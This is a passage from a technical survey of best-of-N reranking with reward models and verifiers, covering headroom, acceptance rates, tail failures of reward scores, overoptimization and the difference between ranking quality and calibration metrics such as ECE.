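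In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) used models that judge whether a statement agrees with a video to choose among answers from a separate generator. In one of their two sets of videos, only 9% of the candidate pools contained both a correct and an incorrect answer, and they reported no reranking results for that set. With five candidates per pool, a random choice from a mixed pool is right at least one time in five, so even a perfect selector could have improved accuracy by at most about 7 points over random choice. A test on such data could easily find no significant gain from a good verifier.

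The other set left plenty of room for improvement. The generator wrote five answers for each of 400 videos. A random choice among them was correct about 43% of the time, and at least one was correct for about 72% of the videos, which leaves a headroom of 29 points. The best of four verifiers, Qwen3-VL-32B, reached about 53% and so captured roughly 35% of the headroom. GLM-4.5V captured about 25%, InternVL3.5-38B about 17% and Molmo2-8B about 11%. Dividing by the headroom separates the quality of the verifier from how much improvement the candidates allowed. A gain of 3 points, for example, would be poor on this set but good on one with only 7 points of headroom.

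Large headroom does not guarantee a large gain. In Iyengar's analysis of the MATH problems, the chance of at least one correct answer eventually reached 98%, while a majority vote over the same model's answers stayed near 43%.

### Did high base accuracy cause the Qwen result?

Fanconi and colleagues suggested that reranking brought no significant gain for the Qwen2.5 models likely because the rewards of correct and incorrect answers overlapped more, and because these generators were already strong, which left limited room for improvement. The second explanation can be checked against their pass@k results, which measure the chance that at least one of k candidates is correct.

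| Generator | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@10 (%) | Headroom at N = 10 (points) | Estimated headroom at N = 2 (points) | Reported benefit from reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51 | 87 | 36 | 14 | Not significant |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 95 | 24 | 12 | Not significant |
| Llama3.1-8B | 49 | 88 | 39 | 16 | Yes |
| Llama3.2-3B | 32 | 75 | 43 | 13 | Yes |

Qwen2.5-3B had nearly the same pass@1 and pass@10 as Llama3.1-8B, yet reranking helped only the Llama model, so limited headroom cannot explain the Qwen result. Qwen2.5-3B was not an especially strong generator either. Its pass@1 was slightly below the 54% that Fanconi and colleagues got by fine-tuning the same base model directly on expert reasoning.

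The explanation is more plausible for Qwen2.5-7B, whose headroom at N = 10 was 24 points, about three fifths of Llama3.1-8B's. But that is still a lot of room, and the experiment drew 16 candidates, which can't lower the ceiling and may raise it.

The estimates for N = 2 come from fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the spread of p across prompts. When fitted only to pass@1 and pass@3, it predicts pass@5 and pass@10 to within about 1 point for three generators and 3 points for Llama3.2-3B. On this measure the four generators look much more alike, and Qwen2.5-3B has slightly more headroom than Llama3.2-3B, for which reranking worked.

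Base accuracy matters in another part of the experiment, where Fanconi and colleagues kept the top k candidates and counted a success if any was correct. For Qwen2.5-7B, keeping 10 of the 16 candidates at random already succeeds on 95% of prompts, so a reward model could add at most 5 percentage points. That limit doesn't apply to best-of-16, which keeps only one candidate.

The remaining factor is the quality of the ranking. If separation within prompts had been as large as the pooled separation (d = 0.37 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B), best-of-16 should have raised accuracy by about 9 points for the 3B model and 10 for the 7B model, assuming normal scores and the fitted spread of difficulty. The paper's confidence intervals for accuracy extend about 2 points either side, so gains of that size should have been detectable.

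A within-prompt d of 0.1 would have produced a gain of only about 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The null result is therefore consistent with a reward model whose scores for Qwen answers depended mostly on the difficulty of the question and only weakly on whether the answer was right. It is also consistent with one that ranked typical candidates reasonably well but gave its highest scores to wrong answers. Fanconi and colleagues reported no within-prompt AUC, so readers can't tell these possibilities apart from the published figures.

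### Verifiers that accept or reject

Some selectors don't produce a fine-grained score. A set of unit tests passes or fails a program, and a language model acting as a judge may answer only yes or no. Two rates describe such a verifier on a given prompt. The true positive rate T is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and the false positive rate F is the share of incorrect candidates it accepts. The share of all candidates it accepts is

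s = pT + (1 − p)F

Best-of-N with this verifier returns a random accepted candidate or, if the verifier rejects all of them, a random rejected one. Counting ties as half, the within-prompt AUC is (1 + T − F)/2, so 2A − 1 is simply T − F. Statisticians call this difference Youden's J. The gain for any N works out as

gain = p(1 − p) × J × (1 − (1 − s)^(N−1)) / s

At N = 2 the last factor is 1, and the formula reduces to the identity for two candidates. As N grows, the gain approaches p(1 − p) × J / s, and accuracy approaches pT/s, which is the verifier's precision (the share of accepted candidates that are correct). Once the verifier has accepted a candidate, further samples don't help, because it doesn't rank the candidates it accepts.

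Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) reach the same limit in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* by studying a procedure that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts. They show that its shortfall from perfect accuracy shrinks in proportion to J.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that the two kinds of verifier error have different effects. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, accuracy still approaches 100% as N grows, though more slowly if it rejects some correct answers. If it accepts every correct answer but also a share F of the wrong ones, accuracy can never exceed p/(p + (1 − p)F).

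Real verifiers usually make both kinds of error, in which case false negatives also lower the ceiling. With p at 0.5 and F at 0.2, the ceiling is 83% if the verifier accepts every correct answer and 75% if it accepts 60% of them.

Agrawal and colleagues collected measurements of process reward models, which judge individual reasoning steps, that show how verifiers with the same J can differ. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of correct steps and 69% of incorrect ones, while GenPRM-7B accepted 52% and 26%. Both have a J of about 0.26. If the same rates applied to whole answers, with p at 0.5, both models would reach 56.5% accuracy at N = 2. As N increased, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B could never exceed 58%, while GenPRM-7B would approach 67%. Rates for whole answers will differ because an answer contains many steps, but the example shows why an AUC or a result at N = 2 is not enough to determine how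 well a verifier will perform with more candidates.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the leniency partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used collection of labelled reasoning steps, 73% of steps are correct but only 14% of complete solutions are. Their method, PRISM, trains the model to score a correct step above an incorrect one that continues the same partial solution. This cut the Qwen model's false positive rate from 69% to 47%, but also lowered its true positive rate from 95% to 87%. Under the same simplification as before, the ceiling would rise from 58% to 65%. They also report better best-of-N results, but they added up scores across solutions with the same final answer, so these results don't directly show whether PRISM helps when only the top candidate counts.

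What happens when the verifier accepts nothing also matters, especially for small N. Iyengar's formula treats that outcome as a failure, which gives an accuracy of

(pT/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

With one candidate this is pT, which is lower than p unless the verifier accepts every correct answer. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, Iyengar found that with a single attempt per issue, submitting only patches that a language model rated above 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. Submitting a random candidate when the verifier accepts none avoids this loss.

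Instead of fixing N, one can draw candidates one at a time and stop at the first accepted one, which Dorner and colleagues call rejection sampling. This takes 1/s draws on average. In the example above, the strict verifier would reach its 67% ceiling with an average of 2.6 draws, whereas best-of-4 would reach only 63%. Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-N for the same average number of draws if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as F increases. On the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets, rejection sampling was more accurate with few samples, and best-of-N caught up as the number of samples grew. In practice, however, sequential draws are hard to run in parallel, and their number varies from prompt to prompt.

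Iyengar shows that taking a majority vote over several verifier judgments raises the ceiling only if the vote lowers the ratio F/T. On MATH-500, with eight language models as judges, going from one randomly chosen judgment to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it raised the acceptance of wrong answers proportionally more, from 50.7% to 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes mostly repeated the mistake, and accuracy barely changed. On the science questions of GPQA, the vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 3.3 points at N = 16.

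The two rates also depend on the generator. Iyengar ran programs that 17 models wrote for HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, through both the original tests and a stricter set. The original tests passed 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs but 31% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's higher p raises the ceiling, but its higher F lowers it, so an evaluator who changes the generator has to measure both p and F again.

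## Why the highest scores matter more as N grows

Within-prompt AUC gives comparisons near the bottom of the score range as much weight as those near the top. Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest score, so as N grows, its accuracy depends on a smaller and smaller fraction of the score distribution, at the top. A reward model can rank typical candidates well and still give its highest scores to wrong answers, in which case sampling more candidates makes the result worse.

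### Accuracy at each score quantile

Take one prompt and give each candidate a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the generator's answers to that prompt that score lower. Let Q(u) be the chance that a candidate at rank u is correct. The best of N candidates has a rank below u only if all N do, which happens with probability uᴺ. The rank of the winner therefore has density N × u^(N−1), and averaging Q over it gives the accuracy of best-of-N:

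V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

with u running from 0 to 1. This is the earlier integral over scores with each score replaced by its rank. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, build on this identity and credit it to work by Khalaf and colleagues from 2025. The weights are the same for every prompt, so an evaluator can average Q over prompts first and still get the benchmark accuracy.

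At N = 2 the weight is 2u, which rises linearly and puts about 2% of the total weight on the top 1% of scores. Within-prompt AUC has the same weighting because it follows directly from V(2) and pass@1. The top 1% of scores gets 15% of the weight at N = 16, 47% at N = 64, and 92% at N = 256.

Suppose 95% of the candidates in the top 1% are correct. A flaw in the reward model then fills the top 1% with wrong answers and scatters the displaced correct ones evenly over the lower ranks. Accuracy falls by about 1 point at N = 2, which few evaluations would detect, and by about 45 points at N = 64.

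The value of one more candidate has a similar form:

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N × (1 − u) dQ(u)

A new candidate changes the outcome only if it beats the current best. The factor u^N × (1 − u) is the chance that the current best lies below rank u and the new candidate lies above u. This factor peaks at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of going from 64 to 65 candidates depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling near the 98.5th percentile.

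Gui and colleagues prove that the accuracy curve, V(N), cannot change direction more times than Q does. If Q never falls, extra candidates never hurt. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) also has a single peak, and the best place to stop is where an extra candidate first fails to help.

### When incorrect answers have the wider spread

The earlier calculations gave correct and incorrect answers the same spread of scores. Now let correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Half of the candidates are correct. The AUC is 0.71, the same as with equal spreads and a d of 0.785, but the two reward models behave very differently (accuracy in percent):

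| N | Equal spread | Wider spread for incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 61 | 61 |
| 4 | 69 | 65 |
| 16 | 81 | 61 |
| 64 | 87 | 50 |
| 256 | 91 | 35 |

With unequal spreads, accuracy peaks at N = 5 and falls back to pass@1 by N = 64. This is because Q, the probability that a candidate at a given score percentile is correct, rises to 69% at the 84th percentile and then drops. Very high scores increasingly come from the incorrect candidates, whose scores are more spread out. Above about the 99th percentile, a candidate is less likely to be correct than one drawn at random. The peak at N = 5 also fits the formula for adding one more candidate, since N/(N + 1) is then about 0.83, close to the percentile where Q is highest.

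Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this as a competition between the highest-scoring correct candidate and the highest-scoring incorrect one. The maximum of n normal draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. Setting the two maxima equal gives a crossover at

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

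where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, c stands for correct and w for wrong. The formula applies when correct answers have the higher mean and the smaller spread. It gives 7.4 for the example, against a true peak at 5. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale and not the exact best N.

The crossover depends only on the ratio of the mean gap to the spread gap, and it rises steeply with that ratio. It is 7.4 for a ratio of 2, 90 for a ratio of 3 and nearly 3,000 for a ratio of 4. Small errors in estimating the two spreads can therefore move the crossover by a factor of ten or more.

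Whether accuracy rises from N = 1 to N = 2 depends on whether the AUC is above 0.5. Where it ends up depends on which group has the stronger upper tail. Combining the two gives the four patterns of Yano and colleagues:

| From N = 1 to N = 2 | Limit for large N | Typical course | Correct answers, if scores are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 100% | Steady improvement | Higher mean, wider spread |
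| Falls | 100% | Decline, then recovery | Lower mean, wider spread |
| Rises | 0% | Improvement, then decline | Higher mean, narrower spread |
| Falls | 0% | Steady decline | Lower mean, narrower spread |

If the spreads are exactly equal, the means decide both the start and the end.

To see which pattern real reward models follow, Yano and colleagues scored a public collection of responses, with 10,000 for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. For the reward model RAMO on GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they report a mean score of −2.8 and a variance of 0.49 for correct answers, and a mean of −4.0 and a variance of 1.4 for incorrect ones. The formula then gives a crossover near 22, compared with one near 125 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on the same answers.

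In 71% of the problem instances, correct answers had a higher mean score but a smaller variance than incorrect answers. If scores were normally distributed, accuracy on all of these instances would fall towards zero as N grows. Yet for the four reward models with full results, average accuracy over the whole collection was still rising at N = 8,192. With the Skywork 8B model, it rose from 33% at N = 32 to 39%.

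Some crossovers may lie beyond N = 8,192. Another likely reason is that many of the score distributions are skewed, with the longer tail at the low end. Much of the extra variance among incorrect answers then comes from very low scores, which best-of-N never selects. Like an AUC, a variance computed from all the scores describes the whole distribution, even though only the highest scores matter for selection.

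### Light, exponential and heavy error tails

Gui and colleagues use a different model, in which a score is the true quality plus an error. Quality is bounded, and the error is independent of quality. For right-or-wrong answers, quality is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. A candidate with an extreme score s is therefore either correct with an error of s − 1 or incorrect with an error of s. The odds that it is correct are the generator's ordinary odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the ratio of the likelihood of an error of s − 1 to that of an error of s.

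With normal errors, that ratio grows without limit as s increases, so higher scores are increasingly strong evidence of a correct answer. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls exponentially, the ratio levels off at e^(1/b), where b is the distribution's scale. With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from a Student-t distribution, an error of 100 is hardly less likely than one of 99, so the ratio approaches 1 and an extreme score gives almost no information about whether the answer is correct.

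| Errors | Assumption about independence | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Independent of quality | Rises towards 100% |
| Laplace | Independent of quality | Rises to a plateau |
| Student-t | Independent of quality | Eventually returns to pass@1 |
| Normal, largest variance for incorrect answers | Not independent | Eventually falls towards 0% |

With p = 0.5 and b = 1, accuracy under Laplace errors levels off at 73% as N grows. With Student-t errors, if any N beats pass@1, some finite N is best. For p = 0.5, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 5, 11 and about 23 for one, three and five degrees of freedom, respectively (fewer degrees mean heavier tails). Increasing the size of the errors from 1 to 3 barely changed these values.

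The last row of the table is the unequal-spread case again. Normal errors are harmless only if they vary equally for good and bad answers, and reward-model training doesn't guarantee that. A heavy tail in the overall score distribution isn't enough to predict failure either. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-N can keep improving if the heavy tail consists mainly of correct answers. The heavy-tailed rewards that Fanconi and colleagues got from their Wasserstein loss could therefore have been harmless or harmful.

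Even in the favourable case of normal scores with equal variance, the failure rate falls more slowly than any power of N, as the drop from 19% to 13% to 9% in the equal-spread column suggests. A perfect selector's failure rate, by comparison, shrinks exponentially with N.

If any share of scores, however small, has heavy-tailed errors, accuracy must eventually return to pass@1 as N grows. When 1 score in 10,000 is affected, accuracy at N = 64 changes by at most 0.64 points, so a test at that size would probably miss the effect. Gui and colleagues conclude that testing on a finite pool of candidates cannot prove that accuracy will keep rising once N exceeds the size of the pool.

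### Experiments on tail failures

Gui and colleagues first simulated 162 combinations of quality distribution, error distribution and correlation between score and quality, with up to 512 candidates. In the 54 combinations that used their main quality distribution, all runs with Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom peaked and then declined, while no runs with normal errors did. With 30 degrees of freedom, the curve was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually decline.

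A higher correlation delayed the decline but did not prevent it. For the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32. In a separate set of simulations, errors were normally distributed but more variable for low-quality candidates. Four of the six runs declined within 512 candidates, including one with a rank accuracy (the share of pairs in which the better candidate scores higher) of 0.828. At least in simulation, a reward model can rank candidates well on average and still fail among the highest scores.

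To test real reward models, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K. Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it. None showed a statistically supported decline when given the question.

When the Tulu-3 8B reward model was not given the question, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at N = 4 instead of N = 64, then fell by 6.0 points by N = 256 (interval 3.2 to 8.8). Accuracy among responses with the top 1% of scores was 3.1 points below the prompt average, compared with 5.4 points above it when the model was given the question.

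A change in chat format at least partly explains the tail failures that appeared when the question was removed. Without the question, the answer stood alone as a user's message. When Gui and colleagues kept the normal format and replaced the question with a placeholder, the peak was at N = 96 and the later drop of 0.8 points was not significant. The controls therefore don't support the conclusion that a reward model needs the question to avoid tail failures.

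The failure also extended below the very highest scores. A peak this early means that Q starts to fall near the 75th percentile. Rank accuracy had already dropped from 0.741 to 0.581, so an ordinary ranking metric would have revealed the problem.

The broadest test used PPE, a public benchmark with 32 responses per prompt from four generators on five tasks. Thirteen reward models scored the responses, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, Gui and colleagues computed the tail excess, the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses minus the accuracy of all 32, averaged over prompts. It was negative in only six combinations, all on the Python programming task MBPP+.

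Only one of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, showed a clear rise and fall, peaking at N = 2 and losing 5.9 points by N = 32. Three others did harm from the second candidate onwards, losing 7.6 to 17.1 points. The top-ranked wrong programs tended to be polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and they more often parsed correctly and included a docstring.

The tail excess also depended on the generator. On MBPP+, the tail excess for Eurus was +13.0 points with programs from Llama-3-8B and −12.7 points with programs from Claude 3 Haiku, so an N that is safe for one generator may be unsafe for another.

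Gui and colleagues then tested whether the tail excess can predict where a limit on N would help. They split the prompts for each combination in half, used one half to compute the statistic and choose a limit, and measured the benefit on the other half. They repeated this with the halves swapped, for a total of 130 tests, and nine showed a clear benefit. The tail excess distinguished those nine from the rest with an AUC of 0.983. Rank accuracy had an AUC of 0.972, and the interval for the difference included zero.

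The two measures nearly tie because the benchmark contains few, if any, reward models that rank well overall and fail only at the top, which are the cases where the measures would disagree. All six reward models with a negative tail excess were bad at ranking in general, with a rank accuracy below 0.54 on MBPP+, and four were below 0.5. With 32 responses per prompt, the top four also cover an eighth of the distribution, which is about right for N = 8 but too coarse to reveal a defect in the top 1%.

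The tail excess indicates the N at which problems should begin. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the tail excess, but computing it requires correctness labels. A label-free alternative, the spread of the scores in the tail, had an AUC of only 0.355.

### Overoptimization and the dispute about best-of-N

Researchers have studied this rise and fall under the name overoptimization since at least 2023, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller ones on its labels and optimized against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

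For best-of-N they fitted the stand-in's score with the curve d(α − βd), where α and β are fitted constants. Here d is the square root of log N − (N − 1)/N, not the effect size, and it measures how far selection moves the output from the generator's usual answers. It grows slowly, from 0.8 at N = 4 to 1.8 at N = 64. The curve describes the decline well but does not explain its cause, which the tail theories try to identify.

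A separate line of theory asks whether best-of-N is the right way to use an imperfect reward model at all. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model by its mean squared error ε² on the generator's typical answers. They compare the quality of the selected answer with that of a better policy, and they bound the shortfall, up to constants and logarithms, by

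C/N + √(N × ε²)

C is larger when the generator rarely produces the answers that the better policy favours. As N grows, the C/N term shrinks because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer, while the other term grows because selection is exposed to more of the reward model's mistakes. With the best N, the upper bound on the shortfall is of order ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-N can do no better. Their method achieves a shortfall of order ε. Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.01 gives a shortfall of 0.046 for best-of-N and 0.01 for their method.

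Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that squared error and average reward are poor measures when all the supervision comes from pairwise comparisons. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the selected answer. They instead measure success by win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats a random one from the generator, and the reward model's error by how often it misranks a random pair of answers. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

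The two results are compatible because they use different goals and different measures of error. In both, accuracy can fall when N is too large. Both are worst-case results, so neither predicts what a particular reward model will do.

The papers disagree less about right-or-wrong answers than their titles suggest. Even Huang and colleagues expect well-tuned best-of-N to be nearly optimal in that case. The bound in Sriraman and Block's guarantee is too loose to be informative here because it grows with N times the reward model's measured error. At least half of all random pairs are true ties (both right or both wrong), and a reward model that never gives equal scores incurs half an error on each. Its measured error is therefore at least 0.25, even if it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one.

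### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to cap N where accuracy on labelled prompts stops rising. Gui and colleagues applied a cap only when the tail excess was negative. Compared with always using 32 candidates, their rule gained on average 0.85 points over the 65 combinations and 9.2 points on the six with negative tails. A rule that chooses at random but favours higher ranks did about as well.

Yano and colleagues try to choose the cap without labels. They fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores as they arrive, treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stop once the estimated crossover has passed. With the Skywork 8B model and a budget of 8,192, this saved 28% of the computation and left overall accuracy at 39%. On the subset where extra candidates were harmful, the rule raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, recovering only a small part of the loss.

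Another approach, from Sriraman and Block, is to draw N candidates and return a random one from the N/M with the highest scores, with M fixed in advance. Accuracy then depends on the average of Q over the top 1/M of scores, so a larger N no longer pushes the choice further into the tail. In the unequal-spread example, choosing from the top fifth gives about 66% accuracy for any large N, slightly above the peak for best-of-N. M still needs tuning, as N does in best-of-N.

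Huang and colleagues' method, which they call pessimism, sets a score threshold and accepts candidates above it with a probability proportional to how far they exceed it. On GSM8K, with a weak reward model and Phi-3-Mini as the generator, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues tuned its main setting but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Even so, many of the differences were not significant.

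Majority of the Bests, a method from Rakhsha and colleagues, uses voting instead. It repeatedly draws smaller samples from the existing candidates, picks the highest-scoring candidate in each, and returns the final answer picked most often. It can succeed when best-of-N is right only 40% of the time, as long as no single wrong answer is picked more often than that. If the same wrong answer keeps getting the highest scores, the vote will choose it too.

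## What calibration means here and which uses need it

Whether recalibrating the reward model can help fix bad selections depends on what "calibration" means. Papers on reward models use the word for at least three properties.

| Property | What it requires | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Average separation | Over the whole pool, correct candidates tend to score higher than incorrect ones | t, d, pooled AUC |
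| Within-prompt ranking | Correct candidates outscore incorrect candidates for the same prompt | Within-prompt AUC |
| Probability calibration | Of the candidates with a score of 0.8, 80% are correct | ECE |

Best-of-N selection uses only the reward model's ranking of responses to the same prompt. But calibration metrics often mix ranking with the accuracy of probabilities. Fanconi and colleagues and Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, both list AUC, which measures ranking, and ECE, which measures how closely predicted probabilities match outcomes, as calibration metrics. A claim that better calibration improves selection can therefore be true only in the sense of better ranking.

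### ECE and the Brier score

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator reads each score as a probability, sorts the candidates into bins of similar scores, and compares the mean score in each bin with the share of correct answers. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of candidates in each bin. Here is an example with 100 candidates and three distinct scores:

| Score | Candidates | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
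|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.14.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In a bin where every candidate has the score f and a share a is correct, that mean is (f − a)² + a(1 − a). Averaging over the bins and rearranging gives

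Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average of (f − a)², so it measures the gap between the scores and the observed shares, and lower is better. Resolution is the variance of a across bins, which measures how well the scores sort candidates into groups with different accuracy. Uncertainty is ā(1 − ā), where ā is the overall share correct, and it doesn't depend on the reward model. In the example, the Brier score is 0.020 − 0.058 + 0.250 = 0.212.

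Replacing the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 with the observed shares 0.75, 0.45 and 0.10 brings ECE and reliability to zero and lowers the Brier score to 0.192. The order of the candidates doesn't change, and resolution stays at 0.058 because the candidates are grouped as before.

### Why rescaling cannot change the selection

Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores of one prompt's candidates preserves their order, and tied candidates stay tied. The top-scoring candidate therefore doesn't change, whatever the value of N. The function can differ between prompts, as long as it is the same for all of a prompt's candidates.

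Temperature scaling and Platt scaling, two standard calibration methods, normally preserve the ranking of answers. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds score by a positive constant T. Platt scaling converts a score s to σ(a × s + b), where σ is the logistic function and an evaluator fits a and b to labelled answers. With log-odds of 4, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.73. A temperature of 4 changes them to 0.73, 0.68 and 0.56, which may be far more realistic, but best-of-3 still returns the same answer. Platt scaling also preserves the ranking if a is positive. If a is negative, the ranking reverses and best-of-N returns the answer with the lowest original score.

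*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point, then calibrates reward models for other purposes.

The proof does not cover some repairs. Isotonic regression fits a nondecreasing function with flat stretches, and histogram binning replaces all the scores in a bin with one value. Both can turn a clear winner into a tie, so the original scores should break ties. Fine-tuning the reward model on new data can change the ranking in any direction.

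When a score is an average over tokens, as it is for Fanconi and colleagues, converting log-odds to probabilities before averaging can also change the ranking. Suppose one trace has two tokens with log-odds of 4 and 0, and another has two tokens with log-odds of 1.5 each. The first trace has the higher mean log-odds, 2 versus 1.5, and stays ahead if the means are then converted to probabilities. If each token is converted first, the second trace has the higher average, 0.82 versus 0.74.

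### Perfect calibration with no selection value

A reward model that assigns every candidate a score equal to the overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, because all its predictions fall into one bin, where the mean score equals the share of correct candidates. But all the candidates for each prompt tie, so best-of-N picks one at random and the gain is zero. Park and colleagues warn that metrics based on bins can give good scores to predictors that collapse in this way.

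After recalibration, the reward model had an expected calibration error of 0.4% on partial solutions from Llama-3.2-1B, the lowest in the study. Scoring every partial solution as zero would have done about as well, because Llama-3.2-1B solved only about 0.4% of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions with a single attempt.

The Brier score does penalise the constant predictor, whose resolution is zero. But resolution, like pooled AUC, can come entirely from differences between prompts. In the earlier example, 90% of candidates are correct on the 500 easy prompts and 10% on the 500 hard ones. If the reward model gives every candidate its prompt's true success rate, the ECE is zero and the Brier score is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the constant predictor, but the selection gain is still zero.

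### AUC, ECE and gain for the reasoning rewards

Fanconi and colleagues report all three quantities in their revised paper, so we can compare the argument with data. Their dense reward has a training target at every token, their interval reward at every fifteenth token, and their sparse reward only at the last token. MedReason consists of medical exam questions. The gains are for best-of-16.

| Generator and reward | Benchmark | Base accuracy (%) | AUC (%) | ECE (%) | Gain (points) |
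|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, dense | GSM8K | 38.4 | 71.4 | 45.2 | +17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sparse | GSM8K | 85.8 | 69.9 | 8.3 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, dense | MedReason | 66.5 | 70.4 | 15.5 | +0.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B, sparse | MMLU-Pro | 43.3 | 68.7 | 9.8 | −1.0 |

The four AUCs lie within 3 points of each other, but the gains range from −1.0 to +17.4 points. The dense reward produced the largest gain despite having by far the worst ECE. Its ECE of 45.2% is too large to come from underestimation alone, since scoring every candidate zero would give 38.4%. The dense reward was therefore overconfident on at least some candidates, but it still ranked candidates well enough to produce that gain.

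Base accuracy differs between the rows and accounts for some of the contrast. If all prompts were equally difficult, p(1 − p) would be 0.24 at an accuracy of 38.4% and 0.12 at 85.8%, so the dense reward on GSM8K had perhaps twice as much room to improve accuracy as the sparse one, but its gain was almost six times as large. On MedReason the same calculation gives 0.22, nearly as high as in the top row, yet the gain was negligible. Either the reward ranked answers to the same medical question poorly, or the generator tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. The AUCs can't be used to tell which, because they appear to be pooled over prompts. The paper doesn't explain how it turned average log-odds into the probabilities that ECE requires.

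The contrast is weaker across the full set than in these four rows. Over all 27 combinations of generator, reward and benchmark, the rank correlation with gain is about 0.50 for AUC and about 0.17 for ECE. The ECE correlation has the wrong sign to be useful, since worse calibration goes with slightly larger gains. The 27 combinations share three generators and three benchmarks, so neither correlation is precise.

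Fanconi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in an ablation on Qwen2.5-3B, where they changed the reward model's training examples and measured the results on GSM8K. With "answer agreement", a trace from the generator counts as a positive example if its final answer matches the expert's. The corruptions are expert traces with deliberate errors, added as negative examples.

| Training examples | Base accuracy (%) | AUC (%) | ECE (%) | Gain (points) |
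|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer agreement | 31 | 62 | 8 | +4 |
| Answer agreement | 56 | 77 | 22 | +8 |
| With altered numbers | 58 | 78 | 34 | +10 |
| With swapped numbers | 56 | 84 | 27 | +15 |
| With altered symbols | 56 | 85 | 31 | +18 |

From the top row to the bottom, ECE rose from 8% to 31% while the gain rose from 4 points to 18. The top row has a much lower base accuracy, but the other four are within 2 points of each other, and among those four the gain follows AUC rather than ECE. The correlation between reward and correctness also rose, from 0.18 without answer agreement to 0.54 with all the corruptions, while the correlation with answer format fell from 0.28 to 0.11. The reward model got better at recognising good reasoning, but its probabilities became less well calibrated. One likely reason calibration worsened is that the corrupted traces change the mix of positive and negative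 training examples, which shifts the overall level of the log-odds.

An evaluator who chose among these five reward models by ECE would have picked the one with the smallest gain.

Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that better calibration need not improve best-of-N selection. They compared the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with a small probe of the generator's internal states. On MATH, the process reward model had an ECE of 18.2% and the probe 7.3%, but their best-of-64 accuracies were nearly the same, at 73.9% and 74.3%. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, the ECEs were 21.6% and 12.1%, and the accuracies were 33.9% and 33.4%. Across retrainings of the probe with different random seeds, the standard deviation on MATH was about 4 points for ECE but only 0.3 points for best-of-64 accuracy.

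### Deciding how many candidates to draw

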